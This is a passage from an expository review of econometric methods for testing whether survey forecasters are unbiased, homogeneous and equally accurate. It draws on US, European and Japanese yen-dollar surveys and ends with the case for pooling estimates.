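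It starts from the problem in Pesaran and Weale's example, where the average forecast fails the regression although every forecaster is rational. Modesto makes the same point about business surveys in *Testing the rationality of expectations using aggregate data*. This happens because each forecast contains information that other forecasters lacked, so it is related to their errors. If one forecaster knows that oil prices are about to rise and another doesn't, the first one's high inflation forecast predicts that the second one's will be too low. This pushes the slope above 1 in a regression on the average forecast.

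For rational forecasters, the formula above gives the group average a slope of (V + D)/V rather than the unbiased value of 1. If disagreement accounts for a fifth of the variance of individual forecasts, the slope is 1.25 in a long panel, and adding more forecasters with equally diverse information doesn't bring it back to 1. Zarnowitz's group averages had slopes significantly above 1 for current-quarter real output growth (1.44) and for spending on durable goods (1.62), as private information would produce.

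The pooled regression has a different problem. All forecasters in a given quarter are predicting the same outcome, so one who predicts a point more than a colleague must have a regression error lower by exactly the slope. Zarnowitz pointed out that forecasts and errors are therefore perfectly negatively correlated within each quarter, and argued that this biases the pooled slope downward. Bonham and Cohen likewise hold that pooled estimates are inconsistent when all forecasters predict the same outcome, meaning that the estimates needn't approach the true value as the data grow.

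This objection is weak for rational forecasters, whose errors are unrelated to their own forecasts, if the panel covers enough quarters. The negative correlation within quarters lowers the slope, private information raises it across quarters, and the two effects cancel. In the example, the pooled slope is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The objection does hold for panels with many forecasters and few quarters, because adding a forecaster doesn't add an outcome. A survey of a thousand people over 10 quarters compares their forecasts with only 10 outcomes.

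The low pooled slopes in Zarnowitz's table are probably not just an artefact. For inflation three quarters ahead, the mean individual slope is 0.36, which is closer to the pooled slope of 0.25 than to the group average's slope of 0.56. But all three slopes come from the same decade of inflation surprises, and the F-statistic of 787 greatly overstates the evidence.

Bonham and Cohen's positive result concerns integrated series, which wander without returning to a fixed level, as a random walk does, although their changes are stable. Two integrated series are cointegrated if some combination of them is stable, so that they never drift far apart. Mitchell and Pearce explain that if an outcome wanders, an unbiased forecast has to wander with it, and the difference between the two has to be stable.

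Bonham and Cohen show that when outcomes and forecasts are integrated and cointegrated, micro-homogeneity makes both the consensus and pooled estimates consistent. The formula shows roughly why. The variance V of the average forecast keeps growing as the series wanders further. If all forecasters have the same parameters, their disagreement D stays bounded, so V/(V + D) approaches 1 and the two slopes converge. Private information still causes errors, but they become negligible relative to the movements of the series. The unemployment rate, where the fraction was already 99%, is close to this case.

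Regressions on averaged or pooled forecasts require the forecasters to be homogeneous. Suppose that one forecaster always predicts 25% more than the actual value and another always predicts 25% less. Both forecasts are cointegrated with the outcome, but the disagreement between them grows with the level of the series. Their average is always correct, so regressing the outcome on it gives a slope of 1 and hides both errors. A pooled regression gives a slope of at most 0.94, although the individual slopes are 0.8 and 1.33. Neither method describes either forecaster, even with a longer record.

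Keane and Runkle had presented individual data as the way to avoid aggregation bias, but Bonham and Cohen concluded that pooling those data does not solve the problem unless the forecasters share the same parameters. This condition, micro-homogeneity, thus became a precondition for pooled tests of unbiasedness. If it fails, an analyst can only test each forecaster separately, with the short records and low power that troubled Zarnowitz.

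The other conditions can fail as well. Growth rates usually return to a typical level, so the argument about wandering series applies better to interest rates or the price level than to real output growth. Mitchell and Pearce studied 33 economists who each took part in at least 20 of the *Wall Street Journal*'s half-yearly surveys. The two interest rates and the exchange rate they examined all appeared to be integrated, but only 71 of the 99 individual forecast series did. The results for the other 28 may reflect short records more than unusual forecasting, since tests for integration have low power in small samples.

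### A homogeneity test that allows for common shocks

Swamy's statistic assumes that forecasters' estimates are independent of one another. Bonham and Cohen needed a test without that assumption, because a surprise in any quarter affects the whole panel. *Rationality and Heterogeneity of Survey Forecasts of the Yen-Dollar Exchange Rate*, which applies their technique to another survey, describes it as a version of the generalised method of moments (GMM) that allows forecasters' errors to be correlated, whether because of common shocks or because forecasters follow one another.

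GMM starts from conditions that should hold on average. For the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, each forecaster's regression errors should average zero and be unrelated to that forecaster's predictions. These conditions determine an intercept and a slope for each of the N forecasters, 2N estimates in all. The analyst then estimates how uncertain they are and how strongly they are related to one another. If θ̂ is the list of estimates, V̂ their estimated covariance matrix and R a matrix that takes differences between forecasters, a test of homogeneity can use the statistic

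$$W = (R\hat\theta)'\,(R\hat V R')^{-1}\,(R\hat\theta)$$

Under homogeneity, W approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 2(N−1) degrees of freedom when there are many periods. If the parts of V̂ that link different forecasters are zero, W equals Swamy's statistic.

Those parts can change the test's result. In the five-forecaster example, shared surprises made up half of the error variance, so Swamy's statistic used twice the correct variance for the gaps between forecasters. Correcting this doubles the statistic after 8 questions from 5.92 to 11.84, and the test then rejects homogeneity at the 5% level.

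The correction needs a lot of data. With 79 forecasters, V̂ is a 158 × 158 matrix with 12,561 distinct entries, and an unrestricted estimate from 42 quarters can't be inverted. The analyst has to keep only a few regular respondents or assume a simple pattern, such as the same correlation between every pair. But regular respondents may not represent the rest, and if the assumed pattern is wrong, the test has the wrong size.

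Bonham and Cohen rejected micro-homogeneity for several variables in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. For those variables, they consider neither the average nor the pooled regression a valid test of unbiasedness. According to Mitchell and Pearce, Bonham and Cohen also found that many individual forecasts were biased, whereas Keane and Runkle had found that individual forecasts were generally unbiased.

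### Which variables, and how stable the answer is

In *Augmented Information Rigidity Test*, McElroy and Sheng give results for each variable in the same survey, but they regress a forecaster's error (the outcome minus the forecast) on the forecaster's latest revision of that forecast. A positive slope means that forecasters underreacted to the news, since those who revised upwards should have revised further, and a negative slope means that they overreacted. McElroy and Sheng applied an adjusted version of Pesaran and Yamagata's homogeneity test to these slopes, with 38 forecasters up to 1990 and 36 from 1992 to 2016.

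| Variable | p-value, 1968–1990 | p-value, 1992–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Real GDP | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| GDP price index | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Industrial production | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Housing starts | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Unemployment | 0.00 | 0.02 |

McElroy and Sheng tested nine more variables for the later period only. At the 5% level, the test rejected homogeneity for residential investment, other private investment, state and local government spending, and the ten-year Treasury rate. It did not reject homogeneity for consumer prices, consumption, federal spending, the three-month Treasury rate or corporate bond yields.

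The homogeneity test's results for nominal GDP and the GDP price index reverse between the two periods. The later panel consists largely of different people, so forecasters may have become more alike about prices and less alike about nominal output. But the test may also be unreliable on these data. The standard version assumes that errors are independent across forecasters, and McElroy and Sheng rejected independence for all 21 combinations of variable and period. The survey also has many gaps. They kept anyone who had answered at least 20% of the time and filled in the missing values using the averages for each forecaster and each quarter. These filled-in values carry little information about how a particular person reacts to news. Their simulations show that gaps hardly affect their main slope estimates, but this doesn't settle how gaps affect the homogeneity test.

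### Adding the group's averages

McElroy and Sheng's main aim was to rescue pooling. They model the common shock as an unobserved factor f that enters everyone's errors and also everyone's revisions:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i x_{it} + \gamma_i f_t + \xi_{it}, \qquad x_{it} = \tau_i f_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here y is the forecast error and x the revision, while γ<sub>i</sub> and τ<sub>i</sub> measure how strongly the shock f affects forecaster i's error and revision. If the regression omits f, the coefficient on x picks up part of f's effect. If γ<sub>i</sub> and τ<sub>i</sub> both equal 1 and f and ε have the same variance, the pooled slope is too high by 0.5, however much data there is. The remedy, taken from Pesaran, is to add the group averages of y and x for each quarter as extra regressors. These averages move with f, so they can stand in for it.

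The remedy can be used whether or not forecasters have equal slopes. If they do, the analyst adds the group averages as regressors and fits one slope to everyone. If they don't, the analyst fits each forecaster separately with the same added regressors and averages the slopes. In simulations with a true slope of zero, 50 forecasters, 100 quarters and strong common shocks, the ordinary pooled regression had a bias of 0.46 and its test rejected the true value every time. Adding the group averages removed the bias and lowered the rejection rate to about 6%.

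In the actual survey data, even the sign of the estimated slope depends on the method. For the GDP price index up to 1990, the slope is 1.53 for the average forecast, 0.66 in the pooled regression, 0.81 when separate individual slopes are averaged, and about −0.4 with either version of the remedy for unequal slopes. Over all 21 combinations, the remedy gives slopes between −0.26 and −0.56, all significant at the 1% level. McElroy and Sheng conclude that individual forecasters overreact to news.

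That conclusion doesn't follow from the negative slopes alone, because rational forecasters can produce them too. Suppose a large group predicts a quantity A with mean 0 and variance 1. Each person first sees A plus private noise of variance 1, then sees A again with fresh noise of the same variance. The best forecast is half of the first signal, and then a third of the sum of the two. The covariance between a person's final error and their revision is zero, as it should be for a rational forecaster. The average forecast moves from A/2 to 2A/3, a revision of A/6 that leaves an error of A/3, so the slope of error on revision is 2. Subtracting the group averages removes A and leaves only the private noise, which gives a slope of −0.4.

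The cause is that all the forecasters share a single outcome, which Zarnowitz had complained about. Once the group's average error is held fixed, a forecaster who is one point above the others must have an error one point below theirs, whatever the outcome was. McElroy and Sheng's simulations can't show this because they draw the individual parts of errors and revisions independently, whereas in a real survey both parts contain the same forecast. Adding group averages therefore doesn't give a clean test of rationality when the outcome is shared, though it may work well for other panels.

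The evidence for overreaction is stronger in regressions that leave out the averages. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, find that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news while the average forecast underreacts. The individual slopes in McElroy and Sheng's data are less uniform. On average, they are positive for all six variables before 1991 and significantly negative for six of the 15 afterwards. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2024) separate the part of each revision that public information explains from the remainder. They find overreaction to the remainder for almost all variables and horizons, and show that overconfidence in private information would make the slope negative for individuals and positive for the average forecast.

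### Do forecasters share a view of how the economy works?

Forecasters can share a view of the economy even if their track records differ. One way to check is to estimate how long each expects a shock to output to last. When a forecaster lowers their output forecast for the next few months, lowering the long-term forecast by the same amount implies that they think the loss is permanent, while leaving it unchanged implies that they expect a full recovery. The slope from a regression of each forecaster's long-term revisions on their short-term revisions measures this belief without using any outcomes.

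For professional forecasts of US output, the average of these individual slopes is close to the slope for the consensus forecast, but the slopes vary a good deal across forecasters. This spread can't show whether their beliefs differ, because estimates from short records would vary even if everyone agreed. Determining whether beliefs differ again requires a homogeneity test, which must account for shocks that lead many forecasters to revise in the same quarter.

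## Yen-dollar forecasts: comparing forecasters without waiting for outcomes

A shock that moves every forecast by the same amount also moves the average by that amount, so subtracting the average removes it. Ito's *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations* (1988), a working paper that became a journal article in 1990, bases a homogeneity test on this fact. The data came from the Japan Center for International Finance, which telephoned currency experts at 44 companies twice a month from May 1985 and asked where the yen-dollar rate would be in one, three and six months. The panel had 15 banks and brokers, 9 exporters, 6 trading companies, 5 life insurers, 5 importers and 4 securities firms. Ito used the 51 surveys up to June 1987. Nearly every company answered every time, so the data have few of the gaps found in the US survey.

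### The test in two lines

Let F<sub>jt</sub> be company j's forecast in survey t, and I<sub>t</sub> the public information at that time. Ito assumes that a forecast has a part common to everyone, f(I<sub>t</sub>), a lasting individual effect g<sub>j</sub>, and noise. The individual effects measure departures from the group, so they average zero and drop out of the panel average:

$$F_{jt} = f(I_t) + g_j + u_{jt}, \qquad \bar F_t = f(I_t) + \bar u_t$$

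$$F_{jt} - \bar F_t = g_j + (u_{jt} - \bar u_t)$$

The analyst estimates g<sub>j</sub> by averaging company j's gap from the panel over all the surveys, then runs a t-test of whether g<sub>j</sub> differs from zero. The analyst doesn't need to know how the companies turn news into forecasts. The function f can even change from one survey to the next, provided it is the same for all the companies.

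If A is the eventual exchange rate, then (F<sub>j</sub> − A) − (F̄ − A) = F<sub>j</sub> − F̄, so the difference between a forecast and the average forecast equals the difference between their errors. An analyst can therefore test whether forecasters share the same average bias before knowing any outcomes.

Ito measures gaps from the panel's average, whereas the five-forecaster example measured them from a benchmark price. He also estimates the noise from these gaps, so surprises that affect all forecasters equally don't inflate the estimate the way they did in Swamy's statistic.

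Ito also regressed the gaps on recent changes in the exchange rate. A company that reacts more strongly to these changes than the others do would have a non-zero slope. He found that the groups differed mainly by a constant amount and hardly at all in how they reacted.

### Exporters expected a weaker yen

Ito's estimates for the six industry groups are below, in percentage points, with t-statistics in brackets. A positive number means that the group expected a weaker yen than the panel average.

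| Group | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters | 0.65 (8.6) | 1.29 (12.7) | 1.83 (6.1) |
| Importers | −0.52 (−3.8) | −0.08 (−0.3) | −0.43 (−1.4) |
| Trading companies | −0.54 (−5.0) | −1.02 (−7.6) | −0.91 (−2.6) |
| Banks | 0.02 (0.3) | −0.23 (−1.3) | −0.94 (−5.7) |
| Insurers | −0.33 (−1.5) | −0.82 (−1.9) | 0.30 (0.5) |
| Securities firms | 0.31 (1.3) | 0.56 (1.6) | 0.74 (1.5) |

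Individual companies differed more than the groups did. About half of the 44 companies differed significantly from the panel at each horizon, and at three and six months one company's forecasts averaged about five points weaker than the panel's.

Exporters earn more when the yen is weak, and importers pay less when it is strong. In the published article, Ito (1990) calls the pattern "wishful expectations" and lists it among his four main findings. The simplest explanation is that respondents' hopes influenced their sincere forecasts. Another is that Japanese manufacturers' answers were influenced by the internal exchange rate they set for their own accounts, which was sometimes slanted to encourage the sales department.

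Ito also considers whether exporters skewed their forecasts to weaken the yen, since the press reported the survey average. He doubts it, because one company among 44 would have to shift its own forecast by 4.4 points to move the average by 0.1. The center also kept the respondents' identities secret, and traders who suspected manipulation would have ignored the survey.

### What the gaps leave out

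The survey began just before the Plaza Agreement of September 1985, when five governments agreed to push the dollar down. On average over the two years, the panel expected the yen to rise 1.4% in one month, 1.4% in three months and 0.04% in six. It rose 2.1%, 6% and 12%. Even the company most optimistic about the yen expected an average six-month rise of only about 5%, so all 44 companies underestimated the average rise at that horizon.

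Ito's test can't detect that error, because it cancels out anything the companies share. The exporters' bias is highly statistically significant but accounts for little of the error. Without the nine exporters, the average six-month forecast would have been a rise of about 0.5% instead of 0.04%, while the actual rise was 12%.

The test also can't show which group is right. At one month, trading companies and importers came closest, expecting rises of 2.0% and 1.9%, but a group that is always biased towards a strong yen will look accurate in any period when the yen rises. Even when outcomes are known, the ranking can depend on the measure used. Elliott and Ito (1999), in *Heterogeneous Expectations and Tests of Efficiency in the Yen/Dollar Forward Foreign Exchange Rate Market*, found that the survey forecasts weren't the best predictors by squared error, yet trading on them would have made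 a small profit on average, though profits varied a great deal.

A lasting gap between forecasters shows that at least one of them is biased. If every forecaster were right on average, their forecasts would have the same average, even if each had private information. Ito allows one exception, since forecasters who start from strong and different prior beliefs may learn slowly. Two years of surveys may be too short to rule that out.

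### Requirements for questions that never resolve

The test doesn't require outcomes, so an analyst could apply it to forecasts of events that may never happen. The analyst would subtract the panel's average log-odds from each person's. Like the others, this test requires repeated answers, and each answer has to add some new information.

Successive answers from the same company tend to be similar. For insurers' six-month forecasts, Ito estimates a correlation of 0.66 between the group's departure from its usual gap in one survey and its departure in the next. With that correlation, 51 surveys contain about as much information on the average gap as ten independent ones. The target date in the Japanese survey at least moved forward every fortnight. If researchers asked people every month for the probability of human extinction by 2100, most would repeat roughly the same number. The test would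 then show that some people's estimates are higher than others', which one round would already have suggested, but not whether those people tend to give high estimates on questions in general.

In a small panel, the average is also a poor benchmark. Suppose four of five forecasters are identical and the fifth is five points higher. The average is then one point above the four and four points below the fifth, so with enough data, all five will test as different from it. Comparing forecasters in pairs avoids this problem, and Ito compared some groups this way. Exporters expected the yen to be 1.2 points weaker than importers did one month ahead, and 2.3 points weaker six months ahead.

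### Unbiased, as far as anyone can tell, and still different

Bonham, Cohen and Abe (2006), in *The Rationality and Heterogeneity of Survey Forecasts of the Yen-Dollar Exchange Rate*, reexamined the Japanese survey with more years of data, but had only averages for four industry groups. They first tested each group's forecasts against outcomes. For six-month forecasts, the errors of all four groups drifted without returning to a fixed level, which rules out unbiasedness. For one- and three-month forecasts, they found much evidence that the groups were unbiased, although past information could still predict their errors.

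A third method, an error correction model, rejected unbiasedness for every group and horizon. Bonham and colleagues suspect the rejections are misleading, because the model tests conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for unbiasedness.

They then tested homogeneity with the method Bonham and Cohen had applied to the US survey, which allows errors to be correlated across groups. Tests on the forecast errors rejected homogeneity across the four industries at all three horizons. The same test on the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression didn't reject it at any horizon, but they gave this result less weight because the regression has low power. Exchange rates move far more than their forecasts, so the estimated slopes are very imprecise.

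Groups can pass a test of unbiasedness but fail a test of having the same bias, because differences between groups can be measured more precisely than the bias itself. The yen-dollar rate typically moves about 3% in a month, so with 51 independent surveys the standard error of a group's average one-month error would be at least 0.4 points. In Ito's data, the standard error of the exporters' gap from the panel is under 0.08 points, because movements in the exchange rate affect both forecasts' errors equally and cancel. An analyst can therefore detect differences between groups long before knowing which group is biased. Measuring the bias itself as precisely would take about 30 times as many surveys.

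The differences also persisted among individual companies in a longer run of the survey than Ito had in 1988. Elliott and Ito tested 42 firms at the 5% level and found significant gaps for 17 at the one-month horizon, 13 at three months and 12 at six. Chance alone would produce about two at each horizon.

### Economists whose names are in the newspaper

The Japanese companies answered anonymously, but the *Wall Street Journal* prints each economist's name and employer next to the forecast. Mitchell and Pearce ran Ito's test on everyone who had answered at least six of the newspaper's half-yearly surveys up to July 2002, which was 93 people for the two interest rates and 79 for the yen. The test rejected the hypothesis that individual effects were equal at the 1% level for all three variables.

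Forecasts differed by type of employer here too. Independent forecasters predicted a Treasury bond yield about a quarter of a percentage point lower, and a dollar worth 1.7 yen more, than a reference group of economists at universities, associations and similar bodies. Mitchell and Pearce argue that because these professionals all had the same public data, the differences must come from their models or their incentives.

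The case for incentives starts from what a forecaster gains by publishing. Mitchell and Pearce take a formula from the economist Owen Lamont, in which the payoff depends on two distances:

$$w_j = R\big(\,|F_j - A|,\; |F_j - \bar F_{-j}|\,\big)$$

A forecaster always does worse when the forecast is further from the outcome, but may do better or worse when it is further from the average of the other forecasters. Forecasters who want to avoid embarrassment may stay close to the others, which economists call herding. Those who need publicity gain most from being right when everyone else is wrong, so they may publish a more extreme forecast than they believe.

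Lamont found that economists who owned their firms strayed further from the average forecast in *Business Week*'s annual surveys. Mitchell and Pearce found the same for forecasters whose firms bore their names. These forecasters' interest rate forecasts were 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points further from the average than those of comparable forecasters, and their yen forecasts were about 1.7 yen further. The yen effect is moderate, since the standard deviation of the panel's yen forecasts was typically about 6.5 yen. Bank economists stayed closer to the average than others. Lamont also found that forecasters become more extreme the longer they take part, but Mitchell and Pearce found a small effect in the opposite direction.

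The two largest average errors on the yen only partly fit the theory. A. Gary Shilling, who ran Shilling & Co., overestimated the dollar by 13 yen on average. James Smith, who spent most of the period at the University of North Carolina, overestimated it by 12 yen. Nobody else's average error exceeded about 7 yen.

A more general problem is that the differences between types of employer are no longer statistically significant once Mitchell and Pearce include an effect for each person. Few people changed employers, so the data can't separate the effect of owning a firm from the character of people who start one. People with unusual opinions may be more likely to start a firm.

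### Exaggerated or sincere

Outcomes can be used to test whether forecasters exaggerate. If forecasters publish their honest median estimates, the outcome should fall below the forecast half the time, whether or not the forecast exceeds the consensus. If a forecaster's true estimate is 2 yen above the consensus but the published forecast is 4 yen above it, and the outcome varies around the true estimate with a standard deviation of 10 yen, the outcome will fall below the published forecast about 58% of the time. It takes around 300 independent forecasts to distinguish 58% from 50% reliably.

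*Herding in the foreign exchange market*, by Allayioti and Garratt, provides the most extensive recent evidence on currencies. It covers monthly forecasts of nine currencies up to December 2024, mostly from contributors at investment banks. Allayioti and Garratt ran Ito's test at the 10% level, so about 10% of identical forecasters would appear to differ by chance. For the yen, 9% of forecasters differed from the average at one month, 20% at three months, 33% at six and 41% at twelve. The one-month figure is about what a homogeneous panel would produce, whereas half of Ito's companies differed, perhaps because Ito's panel mixed industries with opposite interests. The twelve-month figure may be too high, because gaps at that horizon are strongly correlated from month to month and the test rejects too often unless it fully allows for this.

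Allayioti and Garratt then tested for herding towards the consensus and for its opposite, exaggeration. One test, which checks whether forecasters above the consensus later revise downwards, suggested herding in 86% of cases. But a forecast that is too high by accident also tends to come down, without any imitation, and the figure fell to 44% when they used an older consensus. Tests based on forecast errors pointed more often to exaggeration, particularly at longer horizons. A forecaster who sincerely trusts private information too much will also be too far from the consensus, so the errors alone can't show whether the exaggeration is deliberate. Allayioti and Garratt attribute the differences between forecasters mainly to differing views, noise and over-reaction to news.

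If an event never resolves, nobody can run the tests that use forecast errors, and forecasters' incentives also change. The distance between forecast and outcome in Lamont's formula is never known, so an extreme forecast can't be penalized for inaccuracy, but forecasters can still be rewarded for standing out or fitting in. Anonymous answers would remove most of that reward, though the Japanese exporters leaned towards a weak yen even when the public couldn't identify them.

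## Unequal accuracy among professional forecasters, and the case for pooling anyway

Whether forecasters are equally accurate is a separate question from whether they share the same biases. If one is always a point too high and another always a point too low, a homogeneity test will detect the difference, but their squared errors are the same. Two forecasters with the same intercept and slope can also differ in accuracy if one's errors scatter more widely. The distinction matters for pooling because the obvious reason to weight forecasters unequally is that some forecast better.

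### What luck alone produces

In any panel, somebody has the best record even if all members are equally skilled. In 1987 the economist Herman Stekler tried to separate skill from luck by ranking 24 forecasting organisations in each period from 1977 to 1982 and adding up each one's ranks. Roy Batchelor later corrected a formula in the test and found the results consistent with equal ability. But adding up ranks only works if everyone answers every survey, and it barely penalises someone who usually does well but occasionally makes a terrible forecast.

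D’Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, devised a test without these drawbacks. They divide each person's squared error by the average squared error of everyone who answered that quarter:

$$E_{it} = \frac{e_{it}^2}{\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{j} e_{jt}^2}$$

If three people have errors of 1, 1 and 2, their normalised errors are 0.5, 0.5 and 2. A recession makes everyone's errors larger, but the normalised errors still average 1, so nobody is penalised for having answered in a difficult year. A person's score is the average of their normalised errors, and lower is better.

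They then simulate a panel with the same members as the real one, joining and leaving at the same times. In each quarter, every simulated member receives an error drawn at random from that quarter's real errors. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what scores the best, median and worst forecasters would get if only luck separated them.

The data were forecasts of output and inflation, for the current quarter and a year ahead, by 309 participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2009. Among all 309, the top scores were no better than luck would produce. But that comparison includes people who answered once or twice and happened to be right, so D'Agostino and colleagues repeated it for those with at least ten forecasts, and again without the worst-scoring fifth of that group. These are the scores for current-quarter output, with the range that covers 90% of the reshuffled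 panels in brackets:

| Position in the panel | At least ten forecasts | Without the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.32 (0.26–0.48) | 0.41 (0.32–0.56) |
| 25th percentile | 0.66 (0.76–0.82) | 0.73 (0.81–0.86) |
| Median | 0.83 (0.92–0.98) | 0.94 (0.95–1.00) |
| 75th percentile | 1.13 (1.11–1.19) | 1.18 (1.10–1.17) |
| Worst | 6.74 (1.96–3.36) | 2.17 (1.64–2.54) |

The worst forecaster is far worse than luck can explain. Because the scores average about 1, a few very bad records also make everyone else look better, which is why the median in the first column is below its range. D'Agostino and colleagues conclude that a minority forecast very badly, perhaps because they don't take the survey seriously, and that there is little evidence of real differences among the remaining 80%.

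The second half of that conclusion is a little too strong. Even without the worst fifth of forecasters, the forecaster at the 25th percentile scores better than the reshuffled range for all four kinds of forecast. Removing the worst scorers removes some people who were merely unlucky, which should make the remaining panel look more uniform than a reshuffled one. The differences among ordinary forecasters are small but seem to be real.

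### Overlapping forecasts

Meyler (2020), in *Forecast performance in the ECB SPF*, applied the method to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2018. He also found apparently good and bad forecasters at first, but the evidence disappeared once he allowed for overlap between forecasts. Unlike in the US survey, no forecaster was very significantly worse than the rest.

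The forecasts overlap because the survey is quarterly but asks about a year ahead. A forecast made in January and one made in April have three quarters of their horizon in common, so a forecaster who misjudges those quarters will be wrong twice for the same reason. Reshuffling treats the two errors as independent. If each year-ahead error is the sum of four independent quarterly surprises, errors one, two and three surveys apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If the errors are also normally distributed, the average squared error over a long record has 2.75 times the variance it would have with independent errors, so the range of averages that chance can produce is about 1.7 times as wide as reshuffling suggests.

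To avoid overlapping forecast horizons, Meyler used only surveys four quarters apart, which leaves at most about 20 in each subsample. That corrects the test's size but removes much of its power, so his result is weak evidence that forecasters are equally good. Overlap also can't explain the US results for current-quarter forecasts, whose horizons don't overlap.

### Good in calm times or good in a crisis

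Rich and Tracy (2024), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, used the same European survey and rejected the idea that its participants are interchangeable. They kept only people with at least 50 forecasts of a given variable and horizon, which left between 21 and 34. For each one, they regressed the size of the person's error on the average size of everyone's errors in the same survey:

$$|e_{jt}| = a_j + b_j\,\overline{|e|}_t + u_{jt}$$

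A typical forecaster has a = 0 and b = 1. Someone with a negative a and a b above 1 is better than average when forecasting is easy and worse when it is hard. Someone with a positive a and a b below 1 does comparatively well in a crisis. Rich and Tracy tested whether everyone has a = 0 and b = 1, which would mean that all forecasters' errors have the same average and variability.

Rich and Tracy rejected the hypothesis that forecasters were interchangeable at the 1% level for every combination of variable and horizon except point forecasts of inflation one year ahead. They also rejected it for all the density forecasts, in which forecasters assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. For point forecasts of output growth one year ahead, the test statistic was 333, compared with an expected value of 62 if the forecasters were interchangeable.

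An equal-ability test can miss differences of this kind. Suppose one forecaster's normalised errors average 0.5 in calm years and 1.5 in turbulent ones, and another's do the opposite. Over equal numbers of calm and turbulent years, both forecasters' errors average 1. In Rich and Tracy's fitted lines for output growth, one participant ranks 1st of 33 when the average error is a quarter of a point but 21st when it is two points, while another rises from 29th to 1st. A third stays in the top four throughout that range.

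Rich and Tracy's scatterplots overstate the evidence for their description of the panel as two camps, one better in calm times and the other in volatile times. Each forecaster's fitted line passes through that forecaster's average error, so if the estimate of the slope b is too high by chance, the estimate of the intercept a will be too low. Even identical forecasters would therefore appear to fall into two camps. Better evidence that forecasters differ in accuracy is that those who do well on one variable or horizon tend to do well on others. Correlations across variables and horizons are typically 0.7 to 0.8 for density forecasts and 0.2 to 0.4 for point forecasts, although some of this could come from the same surprise affecting several variables.

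Hounyo and Lahiri (2023) also contradict the earlier US finding in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?* Using a bootstrap that allows errors to be correlated over time and across people, they find convincing evidence that some individuals are better. Rich and Tracy ran the same procedure on the European survey and again rejected equal ability, but their figures are odd. For output growth one year ahead, the best, median and worst participants score 0.67, 1.00 and 1.55, all below the simulated ranges for those positions (1.11–1.70, 1.76–2.59 and 2.71–4.21).

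Even the worst forecaster does better than chance would predict. This can't reflect ability, because the real scores average about 1 however skilled the forecasters are. The midpoints of the simulated ranges are 2.1 to 2.2 times the real scores at every position, so the simulated panel is about as unequal as the real one in relative terms. The rejection appears to come from a difference in scale. Rich and Tracy report that their results closely resemble Hounyo and Lahiri's, so the US result may have the same problem.

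These studies disagree partly because they test different things on different people. A few participants in the US survey were very inaccurate, but no one has shown convincingly that either survey has a group of forecasters who are consistently better than the rest. Rich and Tracy's regression is the best evidence that regular participants differ, but their main finding is hard to use because an analyst would have to know that a crisis was coming to give more weight to the people who forecast well in one. Rich and Tracy also built a weighted average that beat the simple one, but it used information available only after the event. Meyler found that the simple average of the panel performed best over all variables and horizons.

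### A wrong common model can forecast better

Rejecting homogeneity is a serious matter for an economist who wants to test whether forecasters are rational, since pooled tests of rationality assume it. For someone who wants accurate forecasts, it is only one consideration. Recall that separate estimates add about σ²/T to the expected squared error, while a common estimate adds about ω². Pesaran and colleagues also work out the best mixture of the two estimates. In the simplest case, the weight on the forecaster's own record is

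$$w = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + \sigma^2/T}$$

This is the same weighting that the random-coefficient model uses for its best guess of one person's parameter. Here is the error that each method adds with 12 past forecasts per person and σ = 1:

| True spread between forecasters (ω) | Separate estimates | Common estimate | Best mixture | Weight on own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 11% |
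| 0.29 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.083 | 0.360 | 0.068 | 81% |

In the middle row, the separate and common estimates are equally accurate, yet with 50 forecasters Swamy's test would reject homogeneity about 96% of the time. An analyst who dropped the pooled estimate entirely because of that rejection would have twice the added error of the best mixture.

Common shocks make pooling less attractive. If they cause half the error variance, the common estimate is better only if ω is below about 0.20σ, instead of 0.29σ. Pooling also does worse if forecasters' parameters are related to their forecasts, for example if the most biased people also make the most extreme predictions.

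### Testing whether to pool

Pesaran and colleagues turn this trade-off into a test of poolability. Its null hypothesis is that separate and common estimates forecast equally well, so that ω² = σ²/T. Under that hypothesis, each individual estimate varies around the average with variance 2σ²/T, half from noise and half from real differences. For one parameter, the statistic is

$$PF = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{D_i - 1}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad D_i = \frac{T(\hat\beta_i - \bar\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

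and a value above 1.645 means that separate estimates are significantly better at the 5% level. D<sub>i</sub> is half of forecaster i's contribution to Swamy's statistic, so the individual estimates have to be more dispersed to reject poolability than to reject homogeneity.

The five forecasters from the earlier example show the difference between rejecting homogeneity and rejecting pooling. After 20 questions, Swamy's statistic was 14.8 and the test rejected homogeneity. Five people are too few for the normal approximation in the formula, but the exact calculation only requires halving the statistic. The result, 7.4, is below the critical value of 9.49, so the test doesn't reject pooling. The best guess is still that separate estimates would be more accurate, because the estimated variance between the forecasters was 0.135, well above the 1/20 at which the two methods are equally accurate.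 But the evidence is too weak to be sure.

When there are several parameters, the poolability test weights differences in them by the values of the regressors for the next forecast. Two forecasters may have different slopes but need nearly the same correction when they predict typical inflation of 2%. The difference in slope becomes important only when one of them predicts an unusual rate such as 8%.

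### Simulations and three applications

Pesaran and colleagues simulated panels of 500 units, estimated the parameters in several ways and predicted each unit's next value. The table gives the median squared error relative to separate estimates, so a figure below 1 is an improvement. "Low fit" means the regressions explain 20% of the variance on average, and "high fit" means 60%.

| | Low fit, T = 20 | Low fit, T = 100 | High fit, T = 20 | High fit, T = 100 |
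|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common estimate, identical units | 0.841 | 0.969 | 0.841 | 0.969 |
| Common estimate, very different units | 0.952 | 1.064 | 1.248 | 1.332 |
| Mixture, identical units | 0.908 | 0.982 | 0.909 | 0.982 |
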